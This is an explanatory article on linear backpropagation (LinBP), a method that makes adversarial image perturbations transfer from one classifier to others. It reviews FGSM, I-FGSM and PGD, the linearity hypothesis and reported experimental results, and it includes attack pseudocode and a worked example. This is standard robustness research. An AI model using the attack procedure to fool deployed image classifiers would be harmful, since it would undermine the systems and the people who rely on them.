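# Linear backpropagation for adversarial examples

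## Adversarial examples, input gradients and transfer

Linear backpropagation (LinBP) is a way of computing the gradient for attacking an image classifier. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass leaves out the derivatives of some or all ReLU layers, which turn negative numbers into zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2020) proposed it in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* so that images built to fool one network would also fool others.

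An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person hardly sees the difference, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly gets the changed version wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS) to search for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. For every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

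### The attack problem

Much later work turns the search around. It fixes how large the change may be and asks how much damage fits inside that limit. Write $x$ for the image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ for its correct class, $r$ for the perturbation, and $L$ for the loss, which measures how badly the network's output fits the label (usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$). The attacker wants

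$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+r,\,y).$$

The condition $\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, which is called the budget. Guo and colleagues mostly use budgets of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03, and add 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255 for comparison with other papers. Some older papers use pixel values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 in those papers is about 0.063 on the 0 to 1 scale used here.

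### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solves a simplified version of this problem in one step. Replace the loss near $x$ by its straight-line approximation:

$$L(x+r,y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_j r_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}.$$

Each term in the sum involves one pixel value only, and the attacker may pick each $r_j$ freely between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The best choice is therefore to go all the way to $+\epsilon$ where the derivative is positive and all the way to $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, which gives

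$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so it moves a pixel with a derivative of 0.001 as far as one with a derivative of 10. Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant therefore changes nothing. LinBP keeps the attack procedure and changes only the gradient it uses, so it changes an FGSM example only at the pixels where the sign of the derivative differs from that of the ordinary gradient.

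Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for a linear function of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ can move the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. For logistic regression, the linear approximation gives the exact worst perturbation within the budget. On the task of distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s, this perturbation raised the error from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. In a deep network, the loss can curve well before the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget, so the approximation may not give the worst perturbation.

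The obvious repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the "basic iterative method"; most of the later literature writes I-FGSM. It starts at $x_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big),$$

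where $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping works pixel by pixel: it pulls any value that has left the interval from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$ back to the nearer end, and does the same for values below 0 or above 1. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one grey level out of 255 per step and, at a budget of 16 levels, took 20 steps. Guo and colleagues used the same step size but ran 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and 300 on ImageNet (large photographs in a thousand classes), by which point the attack had stopped improving.

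Each step of I-FGSM still uses only the signs of the derivatives, but the result depends on how those signs change over many steps. A pixel whose derivative keeps the same sign moves to the edge of the budget and stays there, while one whose derivative keeps changing sign ends up close to its original value.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has nearly the same update. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

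$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ takes a point outside $x+S$ to the nearest point inside. With a limit per pixel, that projection is just the clipping above. What differs in their experiments is the start: they began each run at a random point inside the budget rather than at the image itself. From 100,000 random starts around a single image, PGD ended at many different perturbations but with very similar losses, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better. The name covers some variation. The PGD of Guo and colleagues adds randomness at every iteration, because they found that this helps the examples to fool other networks.

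### The input gradient of a ReLU network

All of these attacks need $\nabla_x L$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. Take a network with $d$ weight layers, set $a_0 = x$, and let

$$z_i = W_i^T a_{i-1}, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) = \max(0, z_i).$$

The last layer has no ReLU, and its output $z_d$ holds the logits, one score per class. Convolutional layers fit this form too, since a convolution is multiplication by a matrix with many repeated or zero entries. The formulas omit constant offsets (biases) because they disappear on differentiation.

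The backward pass begins with the error vector $g = \partial L/\partial z_d$. With cross-entropy loss, $g$ is the network's list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class. From there the chain rule needs two moves. Going back through a set of weights multiplies by the weight matrix:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{i-1}} = W_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

Going back through a ReLU multiplies by its derivative, which is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one (at exactly zero the convention is 0):

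$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = M_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}.$$

Here $M_i$, the mask, is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit whose input $z_i$ was positive and a 0 for each of the others. Alternating the two moves from the output down to the pixels gives

$$\nabla_x L = W_1 M_1 W_2 M_2 \cdots M_{d-1} W_d\, g.$$

As a toy example of what a mask does, let the image have two pixels, $x = (0.6,\ 0.2)$, and let the first layer have two units with weights $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$. Their inputs are $0.4$ and $-0.2$, so the first unit is on, the second is off, and $M_1$ has diagonal $(1, 0)$. Suppose backpropagation through the later layers gives the vector $(0.5,\ 1)$. The mask deletes the second entry, even though it is twice as large as the first, so the second unit contributes nothing to the input gradient. The gradient is $0.5 \times (1,-1) = (0.5,-0.5)$, and FGSM raises the first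 pixel and lowers the second.

The weights are the same for every image, but each forward pass recomputes the masks. The logits are a linear function of the pixels as long as no unit switches on or off. When an attack step moves some $z_i$ across zero, a mask entry flips and the gradient jumps.

The original papers use different notation. Guo and colleagues define the mask as above but write the backward product from the output to the input. The later paper *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses $M_i$ for the product of the weight matrix and the ReLU derivative.

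### White-box attacks, black-box attacks and transfer

Computing this product requires every weight and every mask. An attacker who has them is in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees at most the network's class probabilities and has two main options. One is to estimate the gradient by querying the network with many slightly different images. The other is to build the adversarial example on a different network, to which the attacker has full access, and hope that it works on the one under attack. The first option usually succeeds more often but can take a great many queries. In the second, the network used to build the example is the source network (called the "surrogate" in many papers), the network under attack is the victim network, and an example that fools both has transferred.

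*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes two ways for an attacker to obtain a source network. The attacker can train one on their own data and rely somewhat on luck, or, if they can query the victim network, train one to imitate its outputs, which raises the transfer rate as the imitation gets closer.

Szegedy and colleagues saw in their first experiments that adversarial examples transfer between networks, but unevenly. On handwritten digits, examples built on a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors on a similar network with layers of 100 units. Examples built on the smaller network caused 6.6% errors on the larger one. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors on either network, so the size of the perturbation cannot explain the errors.

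The straight-line approximation gives a rough condition for transfer. If the perturbation is an FGSM step on the source network, the victim's loss changes by about

$$\epsilon \sum_j \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L_{source}}{\partial x_j}\right)\frac{\partial L_{victim}}{\partial x_j}.$$

The two gradients only need to agree in sign often enough on the pixels that strongly affect the victim's output. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this agreement to the largely linear behaviour of trained networks.

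So far the attacker has wanted any wrong answer, which makes the attack untargeted. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class, and the update then goes down the loss for that class instead of up the loss for the correct one:

$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y_{target})).$$

Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, because on ImageNet an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Targeted examples transfer far less well than untargeted ones. When Guo and colleagues ran PGD on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255, both kinds of attack succeeded on the source network every time. On five victim networks, the average success rate was 59.46% for the untargeted attack and 0.23% for the targeted one.

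These percentages are success rates. All the test images were classified correctly before the attack, and the success rate is the share that the network then misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. Guo and colleagues drew 5,000 test images per dataset from those that every victim network classified correctly, and their averages exclude the source network.

### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

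I-FGSM easily beats FGSM on the source network, but Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that it does not transfer better. They trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting weights and attacked one of them on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16 grey levels.

| Attack on copy A | Error rate of A | Error rate of B | Share of the images that fooled A which also fooled B |
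|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

How much worse I-FGSM looks than FGSM depends on how errors are counted. In the last column, which excludes images that failed to fool A, I-FGSM trails FGSM by ten points. Over all images, the two are level on B. (The plain error rates seem to include images that the networks get wrong without any attack, roughly 22% for Inception v3, so only about ten points of the 32% in the bottom row may be due to the attack.) The gap returns if an error counts only when the correct class is missing from the network's top five guesses. B's error rate is then 28% for FGSM and 17% for I-FGSM, although I-FGSM leads on A by 76% to 46%.

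The same pattern appears in some, but not all, of Guo and colleagues' baseline results. The source network is VGG-19 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and the figures are average attack success rates on the victim networks.

| Dataset and budget | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.03 | 26.24% | 22.18% |
| ImageNet, 0.05 | 36.09% | 38.64% |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 55.96% | 63.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 35.63% | 51.53% |

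At the smallest budget on ImageNet, I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM to all five victim models, even though it fools its source network every time. It overtakes FGSM at larger budgets, and on CIFAR-10 it is well ahead at every budget. Taking many steps does not by itself ruin transfer, since randomised PGD reaches a 29.78% success rate in the ImageNet setting where I-FGSM reaches 22.18%.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterated attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to the parameters of the source network. In this analogy with ordinary machine learning, the source network corresponds to the training data and the victim to the test data. Some later results are consistent with this explanation. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023), I-FGSM on a ResNet-18 reached 100% success on the source after two iterations,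 but from the fourth step on its examples transferred worse than those of plain FGSM. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports a similar decline for networks that process sound and video together. Still, overfitting describes the pattern more than it explains it, since it does not predict that CIFAR-10 will behave differently from ImageNet.

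*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) groups methods for improving transfer by whether they change the input images, the optimisation procedure, the loss or the source network. The changes to the source network include making it more linear by removing activation functions.

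## From the linearity hypothesis to a changed backward pass

The idea of improving an attack by removing activation functions from the source network goes back to an explanation of adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues gave in the paper that introduced FGSM. The idea seems odd because the altered network classifies worse.

### The linearity hypothesis

Researchers initially attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. A linear classifier with enough inputs has adversarial examples. In their view, deep networks share this weakness because designers keep them nearly linear to make training easier. For example, a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Sigmoid units have an S-shaped response that flattens at both ends, but people tune them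 to stay mostly in the nearly straight middle.

The success of FGSM was part of the evidence for the linearity hypothesis, since the method treats the loss as linear. At a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, it raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear until the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The error rate was 89.4% for a maxout network, a deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The same paper plots the logits for one image as the step along its FGSM direction grows. The curves are piecewise linear, and the predictions stay wrong over a wide range of step sizes, whereas they would keep changing if adversarial examples sat in small scattered pockets.

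Units in a radial basis function (RBF) network respond only to inputs near a stored centre. A shallow RBF network still had a 55.4% error rate under the same attack, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network.

To explain transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different subsets of the data, so a perturbation that aligns with one network's weights should also align with another's. This would also explain why two networks that misclassify the same adversarial image often assign it the same wrong class.

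"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the linearity hypothesis by generating adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and giving them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. On the images that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap exists because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. On images that the maxout network and the model compared with it both got wrong, the agreement was 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network.

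The difference of 30 points fits the hypothesis, but 54.3% is itself high, since two classifiers making unrelated mistakes on ten digits would pick the same wrong class about one time in nine. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the RBF network has a strong linear component too, because it agreed with the softmax classifier at a similar rate (53.6%). Some digits may also be easy for almost any classifier to confuse. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of shared mistakes, not all of them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later challenged the hypothesis more directly by finding that a network is less linear along FGSM directions than along random ones.

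### Does the hypothesis concern transfer at all?

Guo and colleagues present their method as a practical use of this hypothesis, which they describe as an explanation of transfer. The second of the paper's four reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, did not entirely agree. In this reviewer's reading, the original argument explains why adversarial examples exist and why a perturbation made for one image often works on other images given to the same network. Transfer between networks also depends on different networks learning similar functions, which the reviewer called "a somewhat different matter".

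Most of the 2014 paper is about why adversarial examples exist and how to train against them, but it also directly addresses transfer between networks. The abstract presents the linear view as the first explanation of why adversarial examples carry over between architectures and training sets. The test with the softmax and RBF classifiers comes from a section on this question, which concludes that much of the evidence is consistent with linear behaviour being "a major cause of cross-model generalization".

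In their closing summary, Goodfellow and colleagues say that adversarial examples transfer because the perturbation lines up closely with a network's weights and because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions. If both conditions are needed, making a source network more linear should help transfer only as long as it still computes something close to what the victim networks compute.

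### Linear substitution

To test the hypothesis on a larger network, Guo and colleagues compared attacks built on an ordinary network with attacks built on a more linear version of it. All the network's nonlinearity comes from its ReLUs, so deleting some of them makes it more linear without changing the number of weights, a method they call linear substitution (LinS). Weight layers with no ReLU between them multiply out to a single matrix, so a long stretch of them can compute only what one linear layer could.

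Every gradient attack already uses a local linear approximation of the network, based on its gradient at the current image. Replacing the network with that approximation would not change the gradient at that image. LinS instead replaces the original with a single network that is more linear and is used for all images, and the gradient of this network can point in a different direction.

The source network was a VGG-19, a plain stack of convolutional layers, which classified 93.34% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Guo and colleagues removed every ReLU from its last two blocks of layers. The result is

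$$f'_0 = g'_0 \circ h,$$

where $h$ is the unchanged lower part and $g'_0$ is the upper part, which they describe as purely linear. The victims were a wide ResNet (WRN), a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, three newer designs with accuracies between 96.2% and 96.7%. The budget was 0.03 throughout.

Without further training, LinS lowered the success rate of FGSM on WRN from 39.52% to 28.70% but raised that of I-FGSM from 64.32% to 76.70%. Deleting the ReLUs also lowers the network's accuracy, so Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further from its existing weights) and measured transfer after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data. From the first epoch onwards, both FGSM and I-FGSM examples transferred better from the LinS network than from the original VGG-19.

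The early rise comes with a large recovery in accuracy. Guo and colleagues argue that a network that predicts poorly has input gradients unlike those of the accurate networks it stands in for. Brief fine-tuning improves the network's predictions while the upper blocks stay linear.

### Why transfer peaks and then falls

The most transferable I-FGSM examples came from the network at around epoch 80 of fine-tuning, just after a cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps). Transfer declined with further fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and cite earlier work on overfitting in networks trained to resist attacks, but they do not test this explanation on LinS.

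Ordinary networks that keep all their ReLUs show much the same curve. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten victim networks, the best source checkpoint was saved between epochs 51 and 55. They then trained more networks with a single learning-rate cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked after the cut each time, though less strongly when the cut came at epoch 25, before the network had finished its initial learning. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking.

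*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports a related result for a ResNet-18, in which transfer rose and fell with a cyclical learning rate. The suggested reason is that, after the learning rate is cut, the network settles into one region of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights) and starts to overfit to it. The effect was weaker with the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

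Gubri and colleagues connect the peak to sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Both of their measures of sharpness dropped abruptly after each cut, just as transfer peaked. As training continued, sharpness slowly grew again and transfer fell. This timing does not prove that sharpness affects transfer, but they also trained source networks with methods that penalise sharpness directly. One of these, sharpness-aware minimisation, beat early stopping by up to 28.8 percentage points.

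They also tested an older explanation, that networks learn robust features, which small perturbations cannot easily disturb, before brittle ones. If so, a source model trained on data containing mostly brittle features should transfer better and better as training goes on. But its transfer peaked and then declined, like that of the other source models.

Gubri and colleagues did not study LinS, so their explanation applies to it only by analogy. But an ordinary network also transfers best shortly after a cut in the learning rate, so the best LinS epoch probably benefits both from having fewer ReLUs and from stopping training at a good time. Its lead over the fully trained VGG-19 therefore overstates the effect of linearity.

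The comparison is fairer at the end of training, when adversarial examples from the fine-tuned LinS network still transferred better than those from the original VGG-19. So did examples from a network with the same ReLUs removed that Guo and colleagues trained from scratch. The two networks' examples had similar final success rates on WRN, ResNeXt and DenseNet, so the gain does not depend on starting from the weights of a good ordinary network. Examples from the network trained from scratch fooled the original VGG-19 no more often than they fooled the other victim models. Examples from the fine-tuned network, which still resembled the original VGG-19, fooled it far more often.

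In another variant, Guo and colleagues froze the lower layers $h$ and fine-tuned only the linear part. Transfer again improved at first, but then declined for longer and ended below that of the ordinary VGG-19. They attribute this to the network's lower learning capacity. Because the trainable part is linear, fine-tuning can do little more than fit a linear classifier to features that the lower layers learned for a different, nonlinear upper part. The unfrozen version lacks the same ReLUs but ended above the baseline, so removing ReLUs does not improve transfer unless the remaining layers also adapt. Guo and colleagues call the hypothesis "partially verified", which seems fair.

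### Separating the two passes: the precedent from dropout

LinS removes the ReLUs, so the forward pass computes different logits and the backward pass no longer multiplies by the masks of the linearised layers. The loss of accuracy comes from the forward pass. Guo and colleagues followed a method from research on dropout to test whether the benefit could come from the backward pass alone.

Dropout is a technique against overfitting that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Gao, Pei and Huang (2019), in *Demystifying Dropout*, pointed out that most explanations of it considered only the forward pass. In the notation used for ReLU masks, let $D_i$ be a random diagonal matrix whose entries are 0 with probability $p$ (the dropout ratio) and $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. Dropout after a ReLU layer gives

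$$a_i = D_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = M_i D_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}.$$

The same random matrix appears in both passes. In the forward pass, it removes some of the features passed to the next layer, which acts much like adding variety to the training data. In the backward pass, it removes entries of the gradient, which makes the weight updates noisier.

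Gao and colleagues separated these effects. Their "forward dropout" applies $D_i$ only in the forward pass, and their "backward dropout" applies it only in the backward pass. They varied the dropout ratio from 0.3 down to 0.005 on two CIFAR-10 networks, ConvNet-Quick, which has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the deeper ResNet-20. The table gives test accuracy for four of the six ratios, averaged over four runs. Without dropout, accuracy was 75.79% for ConvNet-Quick and 91.43% for ResNet-20.

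| Network | Dropout in | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.05 | Ratio 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet-Quick | both passes | 75.23% | 76.57% | 76.47% | 76.08% |
| ConvNet-Quick | forward pass only | 69.08% | 74.82% | 76.27% | 75.78% |
| ConvNet-Quick | backward pass only | 74.33% | 75.85% | 75.93% | 75.99% |
| ResNet-20 | both passes | 91.63% | 91.93% | 91.74% | 91.54% |
| ResNet-20 | forward pass only | 90.07% | 91.69% | 91.71% | 91.42% |
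| ResNet-20 | backward pass only | 91.09% | 91.40% | 91.42% | 91.46% |

Heavy noise in the forward pass reduced accuracy the most. A ratio of 0.3 lowered ConvNet-Quick's accuracy by almost seven points, and the curves for a ratio of 0.2 show a high training loss, a sign that the network could no longer fit its data. Forward dropout worked best at 0.05 on both networks. Backward dropout was less sensitive to the ratio and worked best at 0.005 on ConvNet-Quick and 0.01 on ResNet-20. Ordinary dropout beat both forward-only and backward-only dropout in almost every setting, so Gao and colleagues conclude that both passes contribute. The benefit of backward dropout is small, however. Its best result on ResNet-20 (91.47%) is only 0.04 points above the network without dropout.

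Their "augmented dropout" uses a different amount of noise in each pass. The forward pass works as usual, while the backward pass drops the same entries plus a few more, at an additional ratio of 0.0001 or 0.0002. This improved accuracy over ordinary dropout in every setting where they compared the two at the same forward ratio, by between 0.01 and 0.83 percentage points. The largest gain was on ConvNet-Quick at a ratio of 0.3, from 75.23% to 76.06%. On ResNet-20 at 0.1, accuracy rose from 91.93% to 91.96%. With gains this small, the method itself was of little use to an attacker, but Guo and colleagues could use the experimental design, which changes one pass and leaves the other alone.

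LinBP removes the zeros that ReLU masks put into the backward pass, so its effect on the gradient is close to the opposite of backward dropout, which adds zeros. It uses no dropout or other randomness, and it does not train any weights.

### Linear backpropagation against linear substitution

The forward and backward passes can each be normal or linear, which gives four combinations. The ordinary attack uses two normal passes, LinS uses two linear passes, and LinBP uses a normal forward pass with a linear backward pass. Guo and colleagues did not try a linear forward pass with a normal backward pass because they thought the combination "makes little sense". They do not elaborate, but their account of LinS suggests that such an attack would lose accuracy in the forward pass without the expected benefit of removing the masks from the backward pass. The omission leaves their design less complete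 than that of Gao and colleagues, who tested both halves.

A comparison at a budget of 0.03 consists of the remaining three combinations, with LinS included both before and after fine-tuning. LinBP and LinS linearise the same two blocks of VGG-19.

| Attack | Gradient | VGG-19 (source) | WRN | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | standard | 66.68% | 39.52% | 42.36% | 39.86% |
| FGSM | LinS, not fine-tuned | 45.00% | 28.70% | 30.96% | 27.42% |
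| FGSM | LinS, best epoch | 82.28% | 55.38% | 57.60% | 55.50% |
| FGSM | LinBP | 92.50% | 55.64% | 59.70% | 55.82% |
| I-FGSM | standard | 99.96% | 64.32% | 64.82% | 61.92% |
| I-FGSM | LinS, not fine-tuned | 90.86% | 76.70% | 77.44% | 75.02% |
| I-FGSM | LinS, best epoch | 99.66% | 91.36% | 92.62% | 90.44% |
| I-FGSM | LinBP | 100.00% | 91.60% | 92.06% | 89.86% |

LinS before fine-tuning and LinBP use the same weights and ignore the same masks, so at a given image their gradients differ only because of the error vector from the forward pass. LinBP scores about 27 to 29 points higher on the three victims under FGSM and about 15 points higher under I-FGSM. The error vector also determines whether linearity helps or hurts a single-step attack, because FGSM with untuned LinS does worse than FGSM with the standard gradient on every network in the table.

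LinBP performs about as well as LinS at its best epoch. Under FGSM, it leads on all three victim models, by 2.1 points on ResNeXt and by about 0.3 on the other two. Under I-FGSM, it is slightly ahead on WRN and slightly behind on ResNeXt and DenseNet. The 0.24-point lead on WRN is 12 of the 5,000 test images, which is too few to rank the methods.

However, the best epoch was chosen by building adversarial examples at many stages of fine-tuning and checking which ones fooled the victim models. An attacker who relies on transfer alone cannot do this, so Guo and colleagues call this row impractical and include it only for reference. LinBP reaches about the same success rates without fine-tuning the source network.

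## The backward rule and what it does to the input gradient

The layer from which LinBP ignores the ReLU masks is the start layer, $k$. With a gap at layer $k$, the standard input gradient reads

$$\nabla_x L = W_1 M_1 \cdots W_{k-1} M_{k-1}\;\; W_k M_k \cdots W_{d-1} M_{d-1} W_d\, g.$$

LinBP puts the identity matrix in place of $M_k, \dots, M_{d-1}$:

$$\tilde\nabla_x L = W_1 M_1 \cdots W_{k-1} M_{k-1}\;\; W_k W_{k+1} \cdots W_d\, g.$$

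The forward pass keeps all its ReLUs, so $g$ is the error vector of the unaltered classifier, and the masks below layer $k$ record which units were on. If $k=1$, no masks remain and the image affects the result only through $g$. Li and colleagues write the same formula with $m$ for the last layer that keeps its mask, so their $m$ equals $k-1$.

Both products are sums over paths. A path from a pixel to a logit passes through one unit per layer and contributes the product of the weights along it times the matching entry of $g$. The standard gradient counts a path only if every unit on it is on. LinBP also counts paths through units that are off, if those units are at layer $k$ or above. This can add many paths. The last two blocks of VGG-19 contain eight convolutional layers. If eight fully connected ReLU layers each had half their units on, the standard gradient would count one path in 256.

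### The rule in code

Deep learning libraries let a programmer define the forward and backward steps of an operation separately. LinBP needs a ReLU whose backward step does nothing:

```
linear_relu:                  # replaces ReLU in layers k to d-1
    forward(z):   return max(0, z)
    backward(v):  return v    # a normal ReLU returns v * (z > 0)

attack(x, y):
    x_adv = x
    repeat T times:
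        loss  = L(network(x_adv), y)       # true forward pass
        grad  = backpropagate loss to x_adv
        x_adv = clip(x_adv + alpha * sign(grad))
    return x_adv
```

Setting $T=1$ and $\alpha=\epsilon$ gives FGSM, and many small steps give I-FGSM. I-FGSM runs a new forward pass at each step, so it recomputes the error vector and the lower masks for the current image.

### A worked example

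The following network is invented for illustration. It has two pixels, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 3x_2 - 1.2).$$

Let $f$ be the score of the correct class, which the attacker wants to lower, and let the attack start from $x = (0.5,\ 0.5)$. The first unit receives $1.5$ and is on, while the second receives $-0.2$ and is off, so $f = 1.5$.

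The standard gradient of $f$ sees only the first unit and equals $(2, 1)$. LinBP also counts the second unit, which enters with a minus sign:

$$(2, 1) - (-1, 3) = (3, -2).$$

To lower $f$, FGSM moves each pixel against the sign of its derivative. With the standard gradient it lowers both pixels, while with LinBP it lowers the first and raises the second. The effect depends on the step size and on the network that receives the changed image. Suppose the victim network is the same except that the offset in its second unit is 0.9 instead of 1.2.

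| Network | Step | $f$ before | $f$ after, standard | $f$ after, LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (offset 1.2) | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| Source (offset 1.2) | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Victim (offset 0.9) | 0.04 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| Victim (offset 0.9) | 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

On the source model, the standard gradient does better with the small step because it describes the network exactly while no unit switches on or off. The LinBP step raises the second unit's input by four times the step size, so this unit switches on at a step size of 0.05. From then on, the unit lowers the score, and LinBP overtakes the standard gradient at a step size of 0.1.

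In the victim, the second unit is on from the start, with an input of 0.1. The victim's gradient is therefore $(3, -2)$, the same as the one LinBP computed on the source. As a result, LinBP does better even with the small step.

Even with many small steps, the standard gradient misses a better point on the source. Lowering both pixels pushes the second unit's input further below zero, so the gradient stays at $(2, 1)$ and I-FGSM ends at $(0.3,\ 0.3)$ with a score of 0.9. The point $(0.3,\ 0.7)$ has a better score of 0.7 and lies within the same budget of 0.2, but the standard gradient never points towards it.

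A unit that is off at the current input may therefore be on after a larger step, or in another network. The second NeurIPS reviewer of Guo and colleagues' paper took the method seriously for much the same reason, arguing that a gradient cannot represent nonlinear changes in a function and that its predictions can be badly wrong when a ReLU's input changes sign.

However, LinBP does not account for how likely a unit is to switch on. With an offset of 2.2 in the source, the second unit would receive $-1.2$, too far below zero for a step of 0.2 to switch it on. The LinBP gradient would still be $(3, -2)$, because offsets drop out on differentiation. The LinBP step would then leave the score at 1.3, while the standard step would leave it at 0.9.

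So experiments have to show whether counting the units that are off helps in a real network. Wang, Tong and He (2023) tested this in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*. They built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, randomly replacing varying shares of the zeros in the ReLU derivatives with ones, and measured the average success rate on nine victim networks. For FGSM, I-FGSM and I-FGSM with momentum, the success rate rose with the share of zeros replaced and was highest when every entry was one, which is the LinBP rule. When they instead set extra entries of the gradient to zero between two stages of the network, all three attacks transferred worse.

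### How LinBP differs from untuned linear substitution

In a plain feed-forward network of weights and ReLUs, untuned LinS has the same lower part as LinBP, so at a given image both methods have the same masks $M_1, \dots, M_{k-1}$. Write $B = W_k W_{k+1} \cdots W_d$ for the linear upper part. The two gradients are

$$\text{LinBP:}\quad W_1 M_1 \cdots W_{k-1} M_{k-1}\, B\, g, \qquad \text{LinS:}\quad W_1 M_1 \cdots W_{k-1} M_{k-1}\, B\, g'.$$

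LinBP and LinS differ only in the error vector. LinBP takes $g$ from the accurate network, and LinS takes $g'$ from the network without the upper ReLUs.

The squared loss that Li and colleagues use in their theory makes the difference easy to see. Take two weight layers and a target output $t$, so that the error vector is the network's output minus $t$. The gradients are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{standard:}\quad & W_1 M_1 W_2\,(W_2^T M_1 W_1^T x - t),\\
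\text{LinBP:}\quad & W_1 W_2\,(W_2^T M_1 W_1^T x - t),\\
\text{LinS:}\quad & W_1 W_2\,(W_2^T W_1^T x - t).
\end{aligned}$$

The mask appears twice in the standard gradient, once in the error and once in the backward part. LinBP removes it only from the backward part, while LinS removes it from both.

With cross-entropy loss, the difference has a concrete meaning. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $b_c$ the column of $B$ for that class. Since $g$ is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class $y$,

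$$B\,g = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,(b_c - b_y).$$

Each wrong class contributes a direction, $b_c - b_y$, which points away from the correct class and towards $c$. These directions are the same for both methods and for every image. The error vector sets their weights, and only the relative weights matter because FGSM does not depend on the overall length of the gradient. With two classes there is a single direction, so LinBP and untuned LinS would produce identical FGSM examples. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so there are nine directions to weight.

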